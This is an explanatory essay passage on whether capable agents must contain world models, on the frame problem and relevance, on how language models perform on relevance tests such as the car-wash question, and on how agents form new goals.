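An observer knows this table but doesn't know how common matches and jams are, or whether either causes the other. The robot always makes the best choice, and the observer can see only which crossing it takes.

The observer first arranges for a match every day, and the robot takes the ferry. Next the observer arranges that on some days, picked at random, the police also clear the bridge. Let $q$ be the probability that the police stay away. The robot knows $q$ but not whether the police have come today. When $q$ is 1 it takes the ferry, and when $q$ is 0 it takes the bridge. As the observer lowers $q$ from 1, the robot switches to the bridge when $q$ reaches 0.625.

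On match days the ferry saves as much in a jam as it loses without one, so the robot must be indifferent when the chance of a jam is 0.5. A jam can happen only if the police stay away, which has probability 0.625 at that point. If $p$ is the chance of a jam on a match day when the police stay away, then 0.625 × $p$ = 0.5, so $p$ = 0.8.

The observer then cancels every match, and the robot takes the bridge. This time the observer blocks the bridge with probability 1 − $q$, and the robot switches to the ferry when $q$ falls to 5/6. Without a match, the robot is indifferent between the bridge and the ferry when the total chance of a jam is 1/3. The observer's blocks account for 1/6, and ordinary jams on the other days must account for the remaining 1/6, so 5/6 × $p$ = 1/6 and $p$ = 0.2. Matches therefore raise the chance of an ordinary jam from 0.2 to 0.8.

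To test whether jams affect matches, the observer blocks the bridge every day, then clears it every day, and finds the probability of a match in each case by the same method. It is 0.3 both times, so jams have no effect on matches and the arrow runs from matches to jams. The observer has now recovered the whole model without seeing a match or a traffic report.

The general formula for the switching point is

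$$q_{\text{crit}} = \left(1 - \frac{\Delta_1}{\Delta_2}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $\Delta_1$ is how much better the original choice is than the alternative, on average, after the intervention the observer wants to learn about. $\Delta_2$ is the same difference after the contrasting intervention, where the original choice is worse. With a match every day, $\Delta_1$ is 9 minutes and $\Delta_2$ is −15 minutes, which gives 0.625 again.

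Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 problems with two options and two hidden variables, drawing the probabilities, the utilities and the direction of the arrow at random. Their simulated agents chose at random between the two options whenever the worse one was within the regret bound. When the bound was 30% of the original difference in value between the options, the procedure still found the right causal structure in about 90% of the problems, compared with 50% for guessing the direction. These are very small problems, but the result suggests that the procedure can find the direction of the arrows even when agents are fairly careless.

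### Which agents the theorem covers

The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not change the conditions its success depends on. A robot's choice of crossing barely affects the traffic, but its driving affects its location and remaining charge. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do change these conditions, but they do not prove it.

The proof also requires that the best choice depend on the conditions. This excludes the valve that works best half open at any pressure, so the theorem avoids the weakness in Conant and Ashby's claim. There are some exceptions, where a variable's effects cancel out. If a variable makes the ferry's timing more erratic but leaves the average unchanged, a robot that cares only about average time doesn't need to know about it.

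The equal-shares rule is not a counterexample either. The theorem covers agents that do well after every intervention in a very large set, and equal shares does badly after some of these interventions, such as forging one company's accounts. An agent that faces only a few kinds of change can do well with less than a full causal model. Richens and Everitt expect such an agent's policy to reveal only partial causal knowledge.

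The theorem assumes that the agent is told what has changed. An agent that can cope with a change it has to discover could also cope if someone told it, so the knowledge the theorem requires is also needed when the agent isn't told. In that case, the theorem gives a minimum. It does not cover the additional problem of discovering the change, which is faced by the robot that never reads the council's notices and the mouse that doesn't know the cheese has moved.

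An agent trained only on records of matches and jams cannot tell which causes which, however many records it has, unless it can rely on some further assumption. It therefore can't be sure of choosing well after someone intervenes on either of them. Seeing what happens on days when the police clear the bridge would help.

### New tasks in the same world

A new order from the dispatcher changes the robot's task but not the roads. Richens and colleagues prove a theorem about this kind of change.

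The assumed world has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the world moves to state $s'$ with a fixed probability, $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent can see the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other. In this setting, a world model is an estimate of each of these probabilities with a known limit on the error.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also allow alternative sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so the robot's goal has a depth of three.

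For every goal up to depth $n$, an agent with failure rate $\delta$ must have at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance of success. If the best achievable chance is 0.6 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent's chance must be at least 0.54.

To extract the model, an observer gives the agent goals that force it to bet. Suppose the observer wants to know how likely the courier robot is to get up an icy ramp on a single try. The observer offers it two ways to succeed:

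- Flash the left light, then try the ramp ten times and get up it at most $k$ times.
- Flash the right light, then try the ramp ten times and get up it more than $k$ times.

The robot can't influence its luck on the ramp, so it does best by flashing the light for the likelier outcome. Suppose the true chance of getting up is 0.7. When $k$ is 6, the robot's chance of success is 0.35 if it flashes left and 0.65 if it flashes right. When $k$ is 7, the chances are 0.62 and 0.38. A robot that makes the best choice therefore flashes right for every $k$ up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. The observer subtracts a half from the switching point and divides by the number of tries to estimate the true chance as 0.65.

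A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would switch at the same place. It may flash the wrong light only if that light is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the right one. The wrong light is only about 54% as likely to succeed when the chances are 0.35 and 0.65, and about 61% as likely when they are 0.38 and 0.62.

With more tries the estimate becomes finer. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is never larger than

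$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the observer's estimate. Each try uses two sub-goals and the light uses one, so a depth of 101 corresponds to 50 tries. If the true probability is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 at a depth of 101 and 0.0075 at a depth of 10,001. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 has a bound of about 0.022 at the greater depth. So an agent can do quite badly compared with the best and still need accurate knowledge, if it manages to do that well on very long tasks.

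The bound is less informative for rare events. If the robot breaks an axle on 1% of its tries, the bound at a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability of a break. The theorem therefore can't rule out that the robot treats a broken axle as impossible, even though such breakages matter a great deal to anyone who depends on it.

### Agents that plan only one step ahead

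None of this applies to an agent whose goals all end at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices, even if it is optimal, put no limit on what the probabilities could be. The agent only has to know which action is best. If the ramp is more likely to work than the lift, the robot should take the ramp, whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

The proof uses the extreme case in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so the agent's choices are consistent with any probabilities.

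Brooks could still be right about some agents. An agent that only has to react well to its immediate situation can get by with a ranking of its actions, which is roughly what a model-free learner's scores provide. A ranking is not enough when the agent has to choose between long plans, because which plan is better depends on how likely each step is to work.

### The experiment, and a gap between tasks and worlds

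Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their procedure. They generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption that the failure rate holds for every goal. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. The researchers had built each agent around an explicit model and hid only that model from the procedure. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover an agent's model from its choices, but it doesn't test whether agents built without a model develop one.

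The theorem also assumes that the probabilities stay fixed, which limits how far it applies to changes in the world. Richens and colleagues show that coping with a changed world takes strictly more knowledge than coping with a new task. Suppose the robot's state includes whether there is a match today and whether there is a jam. To plan for any order in the town as it is, the robot needs the probabilities of tomorrow's matches and jams given today's state and its own action. It needs to know whether tomorrow's match will cause tomorrow's jam only if someone might start cancelling matches or clearing the bridge. A robot could therefore handle every order the dispatcher gives and still choose badly when the town changes its traffic policy.

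### Random choices and average performance

Both theorems assume fairly idealized conditions, and two papers from 2026 relax some of them. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows agents that choose partly at random, as many trained systems do. Cifuentes proves that these agents must still learn about the world, as long as their failure rate is below one half.

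The result stops there because a robot that knows nothing about the ramp can still keep its failure rate on the observer's bets to one half or less. If it tosses a coin to decide which light to flash, it has a 0.5 chance of success on every bet, and the best achievable chance is never more than 1.

Random choice also makes the agent's model harder to recover accurately. For 50 tries, a true probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, Cifuentes's bound on the error is about 0.12 for an agent that randomises and 0.075 for one that doesn't. The difference shrinks as the tasks get longer.

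Cifuentes also reduces how much the agent must be able to do. In the original proof, a bet on 50 tries covers every possible order of successes and failures, about a thousand trillion sequences. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to do well on average rather than on every goal. The argument starts with a single bet in which one option has a 0.8 chance of success and the other 0.2. If the agent picks the worse option a fifth of the time, its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is 15% below the best possible. An agent that falls no more than 15% short on this bet therefore picks the worse option at most a fifth of the time. If the options are nearly equal, though, mistakes barely lower the chance of success, so good performance is weak evidence of what the agent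 knows.

The resulting bound on the average error has a part that shrinks as the tasks get longer and a part that depends on the average regret and does not shrink. In the original theorem, the whole bound goes to zero as the tasks get longer, for any fixed failure rate below 1. The difference makes sense because an agent with low average regret can remain ignorant about a few parts of the world however long its tasks are, and it may fail to adapt to a change that involves one of those parts.

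Nayebi also considers which causal questions the recovered model can answer. If the agent's actions count as interventions, the model predicts the effects of each. It doesn't generally answer counterfactual questions, such as whether the ferry would have been on time on a day when the robot took the bridge and was late. Suppose each crossing is late on half of all days. They might be late on the same days or on opposite days, and how often each is late doesn't determine which.

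### When the agent can't see everything

Real agents rarely see the whole state of the world, and Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent must learn about the parts it can't see. Cifuentes extends the recovery theorem to partly hidden worlds, though Nayebi notes that the goals in that extension still concern things the agent can observe.

Nayebi explains why hidden states are a problem for an observer. Suppose the robot's camera can't distinguish dry concrete from concrete under a thin layer of ice. The robot's bet on the ramp then combines the chances for the two surfaces. A ramp that is icy half the time can produce the same bets as one that is always slightly damp, so the observer can't infer the hidden facts from the bets.

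Nayebi proves that an agent that bets well must keep some memory of its history when that history makes a clear difference to what will happen next. Suppose two mornings look identical to the robot now, but it drove through freezing fog on one and sunshine on the other. If that difference clearly matters to what will happen on the ramp, a robot whose memory is the same on both mornings will bet the same way on both and be wrong on one. Nayebi calls this belief-like memory because it functions like a belief about what the robot can't see. For the same reason, an agent that works under several lasting conditions, such as winter and summer, has to keep track of which one it is in.

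These results depend on what the tasks test. If the difference between fog and sunshine never matters to the robot's tasks, the robot can forget the weather without doing any worse. An agent may therefore have good reason to discard information that it will need after its circumstances change.

### Having the information and using it

All of these theorems show that an observer who could ask the agent enough questions could reconstruct a model from its answers. Richens and colleagues say that this does not prove that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

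Suppose an engineer with perfect knowledge of a small town writes out the robot's best action for every possible order and every history, and stores the list in the robot. The robot only looks up its next move and never predicts anything, but an observer could recover the probabilities just as well from the list as from the choices of a robot that reasons. The knowledge in the list came from the engineer, much as Kenton and colleagues attribute a thermostat's adaptability to its designers.

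For anything larger than a small town, such a list would be far too long to write or store. This is a practical reason to expect broadly capable agents to compute their answers from something more compact. The theorems themselves, however, apply equally to an agent that looks up its answers in a list and one that works them out by reasoning.

An observer can also underestimate what an agent knows. An agent may know a great deal about its world but plan badly, so its choices reveal only part of what it knows. Researchers who look inside the system, as they did with the Othello network, might find knowledge that its behaviour doesn't show.

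The theorems also refute Brooks less thoroughly than they seem to, because in the bets about the ramp, the robot has to flash a light before it has tried the ramp. An agent of the kind Brooks described would want to try the ramp a few times first. If the world allows that, the agent can learn what it needs at that point rather than in advance. Richens and colleagues themselves conclude that where nobody can learn a good model ahead of time, an agent will have to do some of its learning as it acts, as fast as the world permits. The case for having a model beforehand is strongest when trials are slow, expensive or dangerous, as they would be for a robot practicing on ice with a single vial of medicine and a noon deadline.

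Finally, the theorems take the agent's goal as given. Richens and Everitt assume that the observer knows the utility function and that it doesn't change. Richens and colleagues give the agent each goal in an exact logical language, so it never has to interpret an order or decide what is worth doing. An agent like the robot that heads for green signs can therefore meet every requirement in these theorems while pursuing something its makers never intended.

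## How does an agent find the facts that now matter?

A robot with a perfect world model could still miss a noon deadline if it spent all morning working out which parts of the model mattered. The theorems about world models put no limit on how long an agent may think before it acts. A real agent has to pick a few useful facts out of everything it knows or could look up, in time to use them.

### The frame problem in logic

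In 1969, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to express in formal logic what a machine needs to know to make plans. They had trouble expressing what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

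The obvious fix is to add what logicians call frame axioms, which are rules stating what each action doesn't change. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a system with 100 actions and 500 properties would need almost 50,000 of these rules.

People seem to manage with a single assumption, that things stay as they are unless there is evidence otherwise. Classical logic can't express this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion, whereas the assumption has to give way whenever someone thinks of a new exception (such as moving the object into a pot of paint). In the 1980s researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, shows how one of them replaces all the frame axioms with one rule:

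$$\frac{\text{Holds}(f, s)\;:\;\text{Holds}(f, \text{Result}(\alpha, s))}{\text{Holds}(f, \text{Result}(\alpha, s))}$$

If fact $f$ holds in situation $s$, and nothing else you know contradicts its still holding after action $\alpha$, conclude that it still holds.

In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a case where a related method, which assumes as few changes as possible, fails. Someone loads a gun, waits and fires it at Fred. We expect the gun to stay loaded and Fred to die, but the facts also fit a story in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and Fred survives. Each story has one change after the gun is loaded, so the method doesn't favor either one.

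Later solutions avoid this. For each property, Raymond Reiter's solution lists every action that can change it. The gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it, or if the gun was already loaded and the action was neither firing nor unloading it. Waiting is not on the list, so the gun stays loaded. This takes one statement per property, or 500 in the earlier example.

Murray Shanahan, who devised one of the solutions, calls the logical frame problem "more-or-less solved" in his Stanford Encyclopedia entry, and most specialists have moved on. Gryz is less convinced and cites a 1996 review which concluded that every solution had failed in at least one respect. He also takes the absence of thinking machines as a sign that the problem remains, but this is weak evidence because something else could be holding them up. Reiter's method works when the designers can list what changes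 each property, but nobody can write that list for a whole town.

### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Dennett argued that the logicians had stumbled on a much larger problem that philosophers had missed for generations. He explained it with a story about three robots.

The first robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out of the room. The robot knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but doesn't realise that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

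The designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off as the robot is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

So the designers teach a third robot to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When they shout at it, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences it has found irrelevant, and then the bomb explodes.

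More knowledge wouldn't have helped the second robot. Dennett imagines giving it the correct probability of every effect of every action. It would know that the wheels will make a noise with probability 0.7864, that there will be no live elephants in the room with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997. It would still have to find the fact about the bomb before the bomb went off. A robot like this could satisfy every requirement in the theorems about world models.

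A common remedy in Dennett's day was to give a program stereotypes of everyday situations, each with a note of what to look out for. He granted that such programs coped well when the world matched their stereotypes, but they usually couldn't recover when it didn't. He compared them to insects stuck in a routine. People use stereotypes too, but they can fall back on a deeper understanding. They also check their progress often, which makes up for much poor foresight as long as their mistakes are easy to undo.

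### Why any fact might matter

Many AI programs update only the facts that an action is known to change and assume the rest stay the same. Suppose a robot running such a program takes a cup containing a spoon out of a cupboard. It records the cup's new position but still lists the spoon as being in the cupboard. The first robot made the same mistake with the bomb.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that we can't give a robot a list of everything relevant to moving a cup, because no such list exists. He compared working out what follows from an action to testing a scientific theory, where evidence from any field can turn out to be relevant. Gryz illustrates this with Dennett's story. If the air outside the room is at −100 °C, the temperature matters, because the cold would freeze the bomb and make it safe to pull the wagon out. The bomb's position on the wagon no longer matters if the battery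 is on the floor.

Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Fast search doesn't solve it. In a fraction of a second, a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone first has to think of searching for them.

Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, thought that rules about context would not help a robot find the relevant facts. A robot needs to know its context to tell what is relevant, but it has to recognise the context from relevant features, and so on without end. He concluded that the problem came from building minds out of stored descriptions. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, states a wider problem that doesn't assume stored descriptions, which is how any non-magical system can act in ways that are sensitive to what is relevant in its context. Rodney Brooks's robots, which react to the world directly, don't obviously escape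 this problem. Dreyfus complained that they respond only to fixed features of their surroundings and can't tell when the significance of those features has changed.

Fodor also attacked the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so turning off the fridge changes every particle in the universe. Gryz replies that we don't need invented properties to make this point, since the exact location of a particle changes constantly. We ignore these changes, he says, because they rarely matter to what we do. That seems right, but we still need to explain how we tell which changes matter.

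### What a fact is worth

A fact is relevant if it could change what the agent should do, so relevance depends on context. Decision theory measures relevance by the fact's value, which is how much better the agent would do on average if it learned the fact before choosing.

Suppose the courier robot can take a road that gets it to the clinic on time with probability 0.6, or go to the ferry. The ferry route succeeds with probability 0.9 if the ferry is running and 0.1 if it isn't, and these are equally likely. Without asking, the robot's chance by ferry is

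$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

so it takes the road. If it phones the ferry company first, it can take the ferry when it is running and the road when it isn't:

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.75$$

The answer is worth 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15. Asking what colour the ferry is would change none of these numbers, so that answer is worth nothing. In general, for a fact $X$ with possible answers $x$, actions $a$ and utility $U$,

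$$\text{value of } X = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, x]\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

This is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer.

The robot gains the full 0.15 only if the clerk is always right. If the clerk is right 80% of the time, the answer is worth 0.07. If the clerk is right 60% of the time, the answer is worth nothing. It is still evidence about the ferry, but even after hearing that the ferry is running, the robot would have only a 0.58 chance by ferry and should take the road.

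The value of asking also depends on the robot's other options. If the road improves to 0.95, the ferry can't beat it, so there is no point in asking. If the bridge closes and the road becomes hopeless, asking is again pointless, because the robot should try the ferry whatever the clerk says. A change in one part of the world can therefore make a question about another part worthless, or make it worth asking for the first time.

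Fodor's argument still applies here, because facts that are worthless separately can be valuable together. Suppose the company has a red ferry and a blue ferry, and one of them has a broken engine. Either could be the broken one, and either could be at the dock. If the robot learns only the colour of the ferry at the dock, or only which ferry is broken, the chance that the ferry at the dock is running is still one half. If it learns both, it knows whether that ferry is running, which is worth 0.15. A robot that assessed the value of each fact separately would ignore both. To be safe, it would have to assess combinations of facts, and 20 yes-or-no facts have over a million combinations.

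The formula also covers only questions the agent can ask, and an agent may lack the concept for the fact it needs.

### The cost of deciding what to think about

Suppose each minute of delay lowers the robot's chance of success by 0.01. A five-minute call to the ferry company is worth making, for a net gain of 0.10, but a twenty-minute call isn't. Working this out also takes time. If the council has posted 300 notices and each takes ten seconds to read, reading them all takes 50 minutes. Judging from each title whether the notice is worth reading might take two seconds, or ten minutes in all, which would lower the chance of success by 0.10. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely it is that one of the notices matters, and estimating that also takes time, so a robot that had to justify every step of thought before taking it would never start.

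Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a way out in their book *Do the Right Thing* (1991). They treat a step of thinking as another kind of action, with a value and a cost:

$$\text{net value of thinking} = \text{expected improvement in the choice} - \text{cost of the time}$$

In rational metareasoning, the agent keeps thinking while some step of thought has a positive net value, and then acts. Calculating these values exactly would bring back the regress, so the agent uses estimates that take little computation. For example, it can look only one step of thought ahead and judge each kind of step by how often it has been useful in the past. If calling the ferry company on icy mornings has usually changed the robot's plans, the robot calls on icy mornings without deliberating further.

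The regress stops because the agent simply follows its rule for when to think. Fodor objected that replies of this type assume a limit on what the agent considers without explaining where the limit should be. There may be no general answer, but an agent doesn't need one to do well on average. A more serious worry for an agent in changing conditions is that its rule comes from its designers or its past. Its careful reasoning then depends on something very like a habit, which may direct it to the wrong facts after a change.

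### How people might do it

Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, question whether people use all the relevant evidence, which is the ability that puzzles Fodor. When you choose a dish for your grandmother, you remember that she likes Italian food and is tired of kedgeree. You don't go through everything you have learned about her tastes, and you may forget her remark that good veal is hard to find. People only ever use some of the relevant evidence, so no theory has to explain how they use all of it.

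Sperber and Wilson define the relevance of a piece of information by its effect on your beliefs, weighed against the effort of processing it. Suppose you have a lottery ticket and the prizes are $10, $500 and $1,000. Hearing that you have won $500 is more relevant than hearing that you have won one of the three prizes, because it tells you more. It is also more relevant than hearing that either you did not win $500 or 49 squared is not 2207, but not both. That statement is logically equivalent to "you have won $500" but takes far more effort to process. Learning that something is a fridgeon has little relevance on this account, because nothing further follows from it.

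The mind can't compare all possible thoughts to find the most relevant. Sperber and Wilson suggest that it starts with whatever is easiest to notice and recall. This works because evolution and learning have tuned attention to things that usually matter, such as sudden noises and people's faces. Several lines of thought compete at any time, and the mind puts more effort into the productive ones and drops the rest. Sperber and Wilson think this answers, at least in principle, Hamlet's question of when to stop thinking.

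They admit that they haven't solved Fodor's problem, and that a mind like this would give up on some thoughts that could have proved very useful. It would also do worst when circumstances change, because a fact that never used to matter is unlikely to come easily to mind. The courier robot, for example, has driven past the council's notices every day for a year and has learned not to look at them.

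Shanahan and Bernard Baars suggested in 2005 how a brain could bring distant facts together. In their proposal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many specialist processes work in parallel, each assessing relevance within its own area. Their contributions enter a "global workspace" one after another, a central state that combines material from several areas. A process that dealt only with explosives might have alerted Dennett's first robot to the danger without the robot having to search for it. Parallel work saves time, but something still has to determine which contributions reach the workspace. The processes could also miss the two ferry facts, since neither seems important within its own area.

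Language models use a related method, learned attention. For each piece of text, the model calculates how much weight to give every earlier piece it can use, and training adjusts how it calculates these weights. Because the model can weigh all the available text at once, it doesn't need a list of what is relevant to what. But it can use only the text it has been given and what it learned in training, so attention can't find facts in a notice the model hasn't opened. The weights also reflect what tended to matter in the training text, which makes tests with misleading details especially informative.

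### Tests of language models

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, asked models to guide a visitor to a library. The prompt listed ten facts about the city, including children playing in a square, delayed trains, mimosa in bloom and an apartment building that could collapse at any moment. The models had to decide which facts affected the route. They then had to replan around construction work and a closed path. The visitor also now wanted to take a train to a museum after the library, which made the delays relevant.

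Oka ran the prompt five times in each of 13 models or model versions, and GPT-4o marked the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best of the small open models averaged 28, and several scored 10 or less. These results are only suggestive, because Oka used one prompt, GPT-4o marked its own answers as well as the other models', and Oka ran no significance tests. The prompt also made the task much easier by listing the ten facts, so the models had to sort them but didn't have to think of them.

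Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, tested whether models can keep track of what actions change, which is closer to the logical problem. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on puzzles about crates, trucks, blocks and grids, with up to 19 actions in a row. They compared asking for the answer directly with a step-by-step method in which the model rewrites the state of every object after each action. The method usually helped the two larger models, but not always. These are the percentages of correct answers about the final state in two of the puzzles:

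| Model | Crates and trucks, asked directly | Crates and trucks, step by step | Moving around a grid, asked directly | Moving around a grid, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 95 | 80 | 53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82 | 66 | 67 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76 | 82 | 73 | 69 |

The grid puzzle's description lists every connection between locations, and Wu and Liu suspect that so much detail made it harder for the models to find what they needed. Rewriting everything after each action resembles what Dennett's second robot did, and it seems to work best when there is little to rewrite.

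The models made familiar mistakes. They sometimes changed the state of an object that had nothing to do with the action, or left an object unchanged when it should have changed. They also missed indirect effects. For example, a model might not notice that lifting one block off another leaves the lower one free. Wu and Liu didn't count how often each mistake occurred. They corrected several errors they found in one benchmark's answer key, but lacked the time and resources to check every question. All the puzzles come from small artificial worlds.

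In 2026 several researchers studied the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 or 100 metres away, which gives no list of facts to sort. You have to drive, because the car needs to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) presents this as a modern frame problem, since the question never mentions where the car is and a person immediately assumes it is at home. A model that suggests walking surely has the information that a car wash needs a car, much as Dennett's first robot had the information that the bomb was on the wagon.

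*The Model Says Walk* (2026) put the car-wash question and two similar ones to seven models. Six of them favoured walking in all six wordings of the car-wash question, and got only 9 of 108 prompts right across the three questions. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 right. Removing the distance from the car-wash question moved every model towards driving. The paper also compared it with a question about going to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible, and found that the need for the car reduced the preference for walking by roughly the same amount at every distance. So the models did take the need for the car into account, but they weighed it against the distance when it should have settled the question.

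*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gives examples of the same mistake by Gemini and DeepSeek and calls it salience bias. Any agent that starts from whatever is easiest to notice is likely to have this bias. The distance is given in the question and usually does decide whether to walk, but the agent has to work out for itself that the car must be at the car wash.

The test in *The Model Says Walk* compares how likely each model is to answer "walk" or "drive" immediately, so the models can't reason first. Reasoning can make a large difference. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, a prompt that made one model work through intermediate steps raised its score from 0% to 85%. Extra time similarly helped people override their habits.

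The improvement may not hold in ordinary use. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that the same reasoning instructions gave 100% correct answers in a ten-line prompt, but between 0% and 30% in a sixty-line prompt like one a company might use in a product. An agent at work usually has long instructions and a long history, so the short-prompt result probably overstates how well it would do. The car-wash question is also now well known, and newer models may have been trained on the answer. A correct answer from one of them would be weak evidence that it would notice what was missing from an unfamiliar errand.

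## How does an agent form new goals and decide when to drop a plan?

Once the courier robot notices that the bridge is closed, it still has to give up on the bridge and form a new goal that will help it get the medicine across the river. It also has to avoid changing its plan so often that it never gets far along any road.

### Getting one goal from another

The most familiar way to form a goal is to work out what an existing goal requires. For example, a robot must deliver medicine by noon to a clinic across the river, and the only open crossing is a ferry that leaves at eleven. The robot adopts the goal of being at the dock by eleven, then of setting off by half past ten, and so on until it reaches something it can do now. Philosophers call this means-end reasoning. As Chai and Railton point out, a driverless taxi would be of little use if the passenger had to specify every action on the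 way. They add that most AI agents can currently choose only their sub-goals and plans, while people set the end goals.

Means-end reasoning needs a sufficiently definite goal. If the dispatcher tells the robot to look after the clinic's patients, the robot has to settle what would count as looking after them before it can plan how to do it.

Richardson (1994), in a book on how people reason about their final goals, calls this step specification. An agent specifies a goal by replacing it with a narrower one that adds details, such as when, how or for whom. Achieving the narrower goal must also count as acting on the original one. For example, "get each patient's medicine to them before it is due" specifies "look after the patients", but "get the medicine to the clinic building" doesn't, because the robot could do that when the building is empty.

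Specifying a goal differs from finding a means to it. Bringing patients their medicine on time is part of looking after them, rather than something that causes it. The vague goal of looking after patients allows many narrower ones, so none of them follows from it logically. Richardson judges a specification by how well it fits the agent's other goals. If the dispatcher also wants patients to sleep undisturbed, the robot can aim to deliver each medicine during the day before it is due, so that the two goals no longer conflict.

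An agent can make its goals fit together too easily, though. Someone who wants to be a good parent and also to work every evening can reconcile the two by deciding that being a good parent means earning a lot.

A third source of goals is the unfinished part of a plan. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman observed that people usually commit to a plan before they know the details. Once the robot has decided to take the ferry, it has to find out where to buy a ticket and how to get from the far dock to the clinic. It must find out where to buy the ticket before eleven, but it can leave the route to the clinic until it is on board, when it will know more about the traffic. Leaving details open is useful in a changing world because the agent can settle them when it has more information.

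A partial plan also rules out options that conflict with it. A robot that has decided on the eleven o'clock ferry needn't consider an errand that would take it north at half past ten. This eases the frame problem a little, because the robot now has a reason to attend to ferry times and can ignore roadworks in the north.

### Can reasoning give an agent a new final goal?

In each of these cases, the robot started with a goal. Philosophers disagree about whether the standards of good reasoning can help us criticise our goals or only choose means to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* lists this among the large questions of the subject.

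David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) contains the classic argument that reasoning concerns only means. Hume held that reason discovers facts, and that facts don't motivate anyone who doesn't already want something. A desire can be unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. If you want a fruit because you think it is delicious, you will stop wanting it when you learn that it isn't. On this view, a robot whose final goal is to make a delivery can discover that its route is bad, but not that the delivery isn't worth making.

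Bernard Williams defended a more generous version in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). He argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what already motivates them. His example is Owen Wingrave, a character from Henry James whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. Williams thought the family could criticize Owen in other ways, but couldn't truly say that he had a reason to join. Williams counted a lot as deliberation, including working out what would make for an entertaining evening, which is a form of specification, and imagining what something would be like, which can create a new desire.

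Christine Korsgaard argued in "The Normativity of Instrumental Reason" (1997) that reasoning can't be about means alone. Suppose someone claims to want to be fit but never exercises. If no standard applies to goals, we can't say this person has made a mistake, since we could equally say that fitness isn't really their goal. A person is at fault for not taking the means only if they are committed to the goal as something worth pursuing, and that commitment requires standards for goals. Her argument is persuasive about agents that can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. But it doesn't show that they would all use the same standard, and one of them might endorse its strongest desire.

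In *Practical Induction* (1997), Elijah Millgram proposed that people learn what matters from experience, much as they learn facts. Someone might take a job for the money, find over some months that training the apprentices is absorbing, and conclude that teaching is worth doing for its own sake. Millgram thought that people need this ability in unfamiliar surroundings, where the goals they arrived with may no longer suit them. An agent that could only find means to its old goals would have no way to replace them.

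A follower of Hume can reply that this person wanted absorbing work all along and has found a way to get it. But we can explain any new goal this way, by crediting the person with an older, vaguer goal that it serves, and we can't tell from their behaviour which description is right. If the older goal is as vague as "a good life", the person has still had to learn nearly everything about what to aim for. The important difference for an agent in new circumstances is therefore whether its goal is loose enough that it can learn more about what to aim for, or fixed in detail.

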